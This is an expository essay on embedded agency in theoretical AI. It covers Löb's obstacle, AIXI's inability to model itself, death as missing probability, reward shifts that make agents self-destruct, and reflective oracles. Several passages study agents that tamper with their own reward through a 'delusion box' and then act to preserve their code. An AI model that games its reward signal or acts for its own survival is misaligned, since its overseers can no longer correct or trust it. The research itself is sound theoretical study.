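Another objection is that the obstacle comes from confusing belief with proof. Anyone who uses a logic L has to believe that its proofs are correct, although L can't prove this. On this view, the belief connects L to the world and isn't a statement within L. An agent that trusts its own proofs in L should then trust the same proofs when a successor finds them, and the obstacle disappears.

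A critic replied that the belief must affect what the agent does. If the agent uses "L is sound" as a premise, it is in effect reasoning in a stronger logic, L′. It can then trust a successor that reasons only in L, but not one that reasons in L′ as it does. If the agent never uses the belief as a premise, it reasons exactly as before and still can't conclude that the successor's acts are good.

The proponent answered that the successor's beliefs don't matter as long as it produces valid proofs in L. This answer works for a subordinate that only proves things for the parent, much as in Weaver's proposal. But a successor that relies only on L can't justify building another successor that relies on L, so logical strength still runs out over successive generations.

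Replacing proof with belief is also not enough by itself, because Löb's theorem affects the standard logics of belief too. Ahrenbach notes that most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. A defender of the objection would have to say which of the theorem's conditions the agent's beliefs do not meet, and how the agent would then decide whether to build a successor.

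## What happens if the agent leaves itself out of its model?

An agent can avoid the problems of reasoning about itself by leaving itself out of its model of the world. The best-known formal example is AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It maximizes expected reward and can learn any environment that a computer could simulate. No computer could run AIXI itself, so it serves as a theoretical standard.

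### How AIXI chooses

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. It doesn't know its environment, so it spreads its belief over all the environments in a very broad class of programs. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives each environment ν a starting weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. AIXI updates these weights as percepts arrive and follows the plan with the highest expected total of future rewards.

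Each environment assigns probabilities to percepts given any sequence of acts, but not to the acts themselves, which are free inputs. To evaluate the self-destruction offer, AIXI feeds "accept" and "decline" into its environments separately. Once it has learned the terms, it calculates −99 for accepting and 0 for declining, so it declines.

AIXI's model contains no statement about whether AIXI declines, so a claim about declining can't become true just because AIXI accepts, and a spurious proof can't arise. AIXI also never divides by the probability of an act. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) uses Levi's slogan to say that for AIXI, deliberation crowds out prediction.

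AIXI can still be wrong about an act and never find out. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, discuss earlier work on "dogmatic beliefs", such as a strong initial belief that any change of policy leads to disaster. An agent with this belief never changes its policy, so it never gets evidence against the belief. Different starting weights would remove this error. In Troll Bridge, by contrast, the agent refuses to cross regardless of its initial beliefs.

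### What AIXI cannot represent

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes' view that mind and body are separate. AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. It can't include itself among its hypotheses because it is harder to compute than any environment it considers. For the same reason, it has no hypothesis that exactly describes a world containing a second AIXI, and its predictions in such a world are not guaranteed to become accurate.

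Wyeth illustrates the practical problem with an example suggested by Samuel Alexander. A robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. A robot that reasons like AIXI plans its future actions instead of predicting them, so however often it has misbehaved in a room, it goes back in planning to behave properly. One repair, which Wyeth calls "hardened AIXI", recomputes at every step what the agent would have chosen in the past, so that it can treat any difference from what actually happened as an effect of the environment.

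### Death as missing probability

AIXI has one way to represent its own end. Some of the programs in its class run forever without producing another percept, and no algorithm can find and remove them all. The probabilities of the possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. If the only two possible percepts have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the missing 0.1 can represent the probability that no percept follows.

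Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the probability that the agent dies. AIXI's policy chooses an act based on a history ending in a percept, so if no further percept arrives, the agent never acts again. They prove that the agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0, because such a state would add only zeros to the expected total and the missing probability also adds nothing. This value follows from how AIXI adds up rewards, so no designer has to choose it.

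This makes the agent's attitude to death depend on the scale of its rewards. Consider an agent that knows its environment and has an act available that would certainly kill it at once. Martin and colleagues prove two results:

- If no reward is negative, the agent avoids that act, as long as some other act has a positive value.
- If all rewards are negative, the agent takes that act or another that is just as deadly.

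Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, because it changes the value of every policy by the same amount. But a dead agent receives no more rewards, so it receives the constant only while it is alive.

### A paid self-destruction case

Suppose the self-destruction offer now pays out over time. The discount factor is 0.9, which means that a reward counts for 0.9 times as much with each step of delay. Declining earns 0.5 at every step, for a total of 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.5 × 10 = 5. Accepting earns 1 immediately and is followed by death, for a total of 1. The agent declines. Now subtract 1 from every reward:

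| | Total for declining | Total for accepting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 5 | 1 | Decline |
| 1 subtracted from every reward | −5 | 0 | Accept |
| 1 subtracted, and death also earns −1 a step | −5 | −9 | Decline |

In the second row, declining earns −0.5 a step, while accepting earns 0 once and nothing after that, so the agent destroys itself to escape its negative rewards. In the last row, death is an ordinary state whose reward falls by 1 like the others, from 0 to −1. Declining then earns 4 more than accepting, as it did originally.

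Subtracting anything above 4/9 is enough to change the choice, even if the rewards stay positive. If we subtract 0.45, declining earns 0.05 a step, for a total of 0.5, but accepting earns 0.55.

This error differs from a spurious proof. Given its rewards and the value of 0 for death, the agent has the correct total for both acts, and neither total depends on which act it will take. A large enough reward for declining would change this agent's choice, but not the meliorizer's. A designer can fix the error by giving death an explicit reward. Changing the meliorizer's payoffs would not help, because they were already right.

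Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use this effect as a safety measure. Once an agent with negative rewards became capable enough to destroy itself, it would have a reason to do so instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

### Why AIXI grows more confident that it will survive

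AIXI also has trouble learning how dangerous its environment is. Suppose every step carries a 10% risk of death. AIXI's hypotheses include the true environment and a safe version that produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills the agent. Surviving a step has a probability of 0.9 under the true hypothesis and 1 under the safe one, so each survival makes the true hypothesis less probable. If the two start out equally probable and we ignore all others, the true one has a probability of about 0.5% after 50 steps, even though the next step still carries a 10% risk of death.

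Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky hypothesis, and the agent can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's belief in the risky environment never rises relative to its belief in the safe version, and that its estimate of the risk on its actual path tends to zero. They call this an observation selection effect, because AIXI sees only histories in which it has survived.

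The result doesn't extend to acts that AIXI avoids. Suppose AIXI can either do something perfectly safe or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so the hypothesis that jumping is fatal and the hypothesis that it is harmless both predict everything AIXI sees, and their relative weights never change. AIXI becomes sure that it will live forever, but not that it would survive a jump. In the same way, an agent that declines every offer of self-destruction can keep believing that accepting would kill it.

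### Does missing probability really mean death?

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the agent's chance of dying. A program that stops producing percepts may just be a hypothesis that has stopped making predictions. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. A cautious agent would then assign that probability to the worst possible continuation.

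If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, so the agent values its acts exactly as it would if the gap meant death. The two interpretations differ when the same constant is added to every reward. If the original rewards range from 0 to 1, subtracting 1 makes the worst continuation a reward of −1 at each step, as in the last row of the table, and the agent still declines. If the gap means the worst continuation, adding a constant never changes the agent's choice.

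Wyeth and Hutter also give an example in which caution of this kind leads to more risk. One act always gives a reward of 1. The other gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Successive steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If ending means death, always taking the safe act is worth 1 and always taking the risky act is worth 2/3. But 1 is the lowest reward in this environment, so an agent that fills the gap with the worst continuation expects at least 1 at every step. For that agent, always taking the risky act is worth 4/3. Wyeth and Hutter suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability, and don't claim that ignorance justifies assuming the worst.

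### Agents whose code the environment can change

Another way to represent damage is to store the agent's program inside the environment. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* studies agents modeled on AIXI whose code the environment can read and rewrite. At each step the agent chooses an action and proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program that will actually run. That program runs on an infinitely fast device outside the environment, so the environment can damage the agent's code but not the device.

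The agent also has a "delusion box", which lets it alter its observations before it receives them. A reward-seeking agent uses the box to set its reward to the maximum of 1 at every step. It then has nothing to gain from the rest of the world, but it can still lose its code. In a simple case, the only program that can replace its code does the same thing at every step and sets the box to give no reward. The reward is then 1 exactly when the original code is intact. An agent that wants only to preserve its code has the same utility function, so the two behave identically if both know their environment. The reward-seeking agent would gain nothing from an offer of a reward of 1 for self-destruction, since it already gets 1 at every step.

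Ring and Orseau support this with an informal argument about a special case, and they expect learning agents to behave similarly in the long run. They also argue that an agent concerned only with survival may stop exploring. Suppose the environment deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain act. Once the agent considers deletion likely enough, it never takes the act again, so it wouldn't notice if the act became harmless.

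These agents can foresee that a different program might make their later choices, but they still treat the current act as a free input, so spurious proofs cannot affect that choice. Orseau and Ring later went further and modeled the agent as just some of the bits in the environment. Wyeth and Hutter, in their paper on embeddedness, think this model captures every problem of being part of the world but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

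### Putting the agent back with a reflective oracle

The obvious way to include AIXI's acts in its model is to predict them along with the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent "joint AIXI". Its acts still come from a process that is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the usual guarantees about learning don't apply. They consider an environment that copies each act back to the agent as a percept. For some sequences of acts, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will match the act. These are worst-case sequences, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. Rescaling its probabilities so that they add up to 1 lets it learn deterministic environments like this one.

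A more thorough solution is to make the agent no harder to compute than its hypotheses. Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced the reflective oracle for this purpose in 2015. Given a program and a number p, the oracle answers whether the program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than p, even if the program consults the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

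The random answers allow it to handle a program that tries to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Suppose a program asks whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no:

1. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong.
2. If the oracle always answered no, the program would always output 1, so that answer would be wrong too.
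3. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half. The oracle may then answer at random, so its answers are consistent.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes how the oracle also handles programs that never finish. It assigns their missing probability to the possible outputs, so that the total is always 1. A model built this way has no missing probability to interpret as death, so a designer who wanted the agent to consider death would have to include it as an explicit state with its own reward.

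No program can act as a reflective oracle, but for some of these oracles a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answers, without showing when it has done so. An agent with access to the oracle can include itself and other agents of the same kind among its hypotheses. Wyeth and colleagues prove that such agents can learn to respond almost optimally to one another even if they don't initially know what game they are playing. The researchers find it hard to justify the assumption that separate agents share one oracle, though sharing is more plausible when a single agent uses the oracle to model both itself and its environment.

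### Universal agents that predict themselves

*Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, defines an agent called Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later acts instead of planning them. At each step, it takes the act that looks best assuming it will then behave as predicted. The paper argues that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, provided that the agent's real policy is among those it considers. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a set of policies that meets this condition.

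The argument also assumes that the agent makes reasonable predictions about situations it never enters, and this assumption can fail. Wyeth gives the example of an agent that is an excellent swimmer and wants to get from one island to another. Its best plan is to swim. But if it only predicts its later actions, it may predict that it would choose to sink, so it never jumps in and never finds out that it would have swum. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes a universal agent that predicts its future rewards directly, and uses similar methods to show that Self-AIXI becomes nearly optimal without the earlier special assumptions.

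Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Wyeth combines them in "self-reflective AIXI", which uses a reflective oracle to predict acts and percepts together. In the radiation example, this agent can learn that it tends to misbehave in certain rooms, so it can avoid them. It never has to divide by zero, because it gives every finite history a positive probability. It is still unknown what happens when experience drives the probability of an act very close to zero. Wyeth also tried to prove that the agent is nearly optimal if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing as it does now, but later found a gap in the proof and doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

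Meulemans and colleagues develop the same idea for worlds with several agents. Their agents consider whole "universes", each describing the agent and its surroundings together. The agents choose by conditional expected utility, so an agent can cooperate with an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a "reflective universal inductor" exists, which offers an alternative to reflective oracles. This predictor can consistently predict universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites this work as a recent solution to AIXI's inability to model itself as part of its environment.

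Meulemans and colleagues require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that every possible history has a positive probability, so that conditional expected utilities are always defined. The agent meets this requirement if its hypotheses include one universe in which everything happens at random. As with logical inductors, this doesn't ensure that the agent has the right value for an act it rarely takes. Even if the true universe is among its hypotheses, its predictions are only guaranteed to become accurate for the history it experiences.

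Putting the agent back into its model may make such errors harder to correct. AIXI learns nothing about the environment from taking an unusual act until the next percept arrives. But for an agent that also predicts its own acts, an act it hardly ever takes is evidence that it is in an unusual universe, much as going right was evidence of damage by a cosmic ray. Meulemans and colleagues warn that this link could worsen dogmatic beliefs about disaster.
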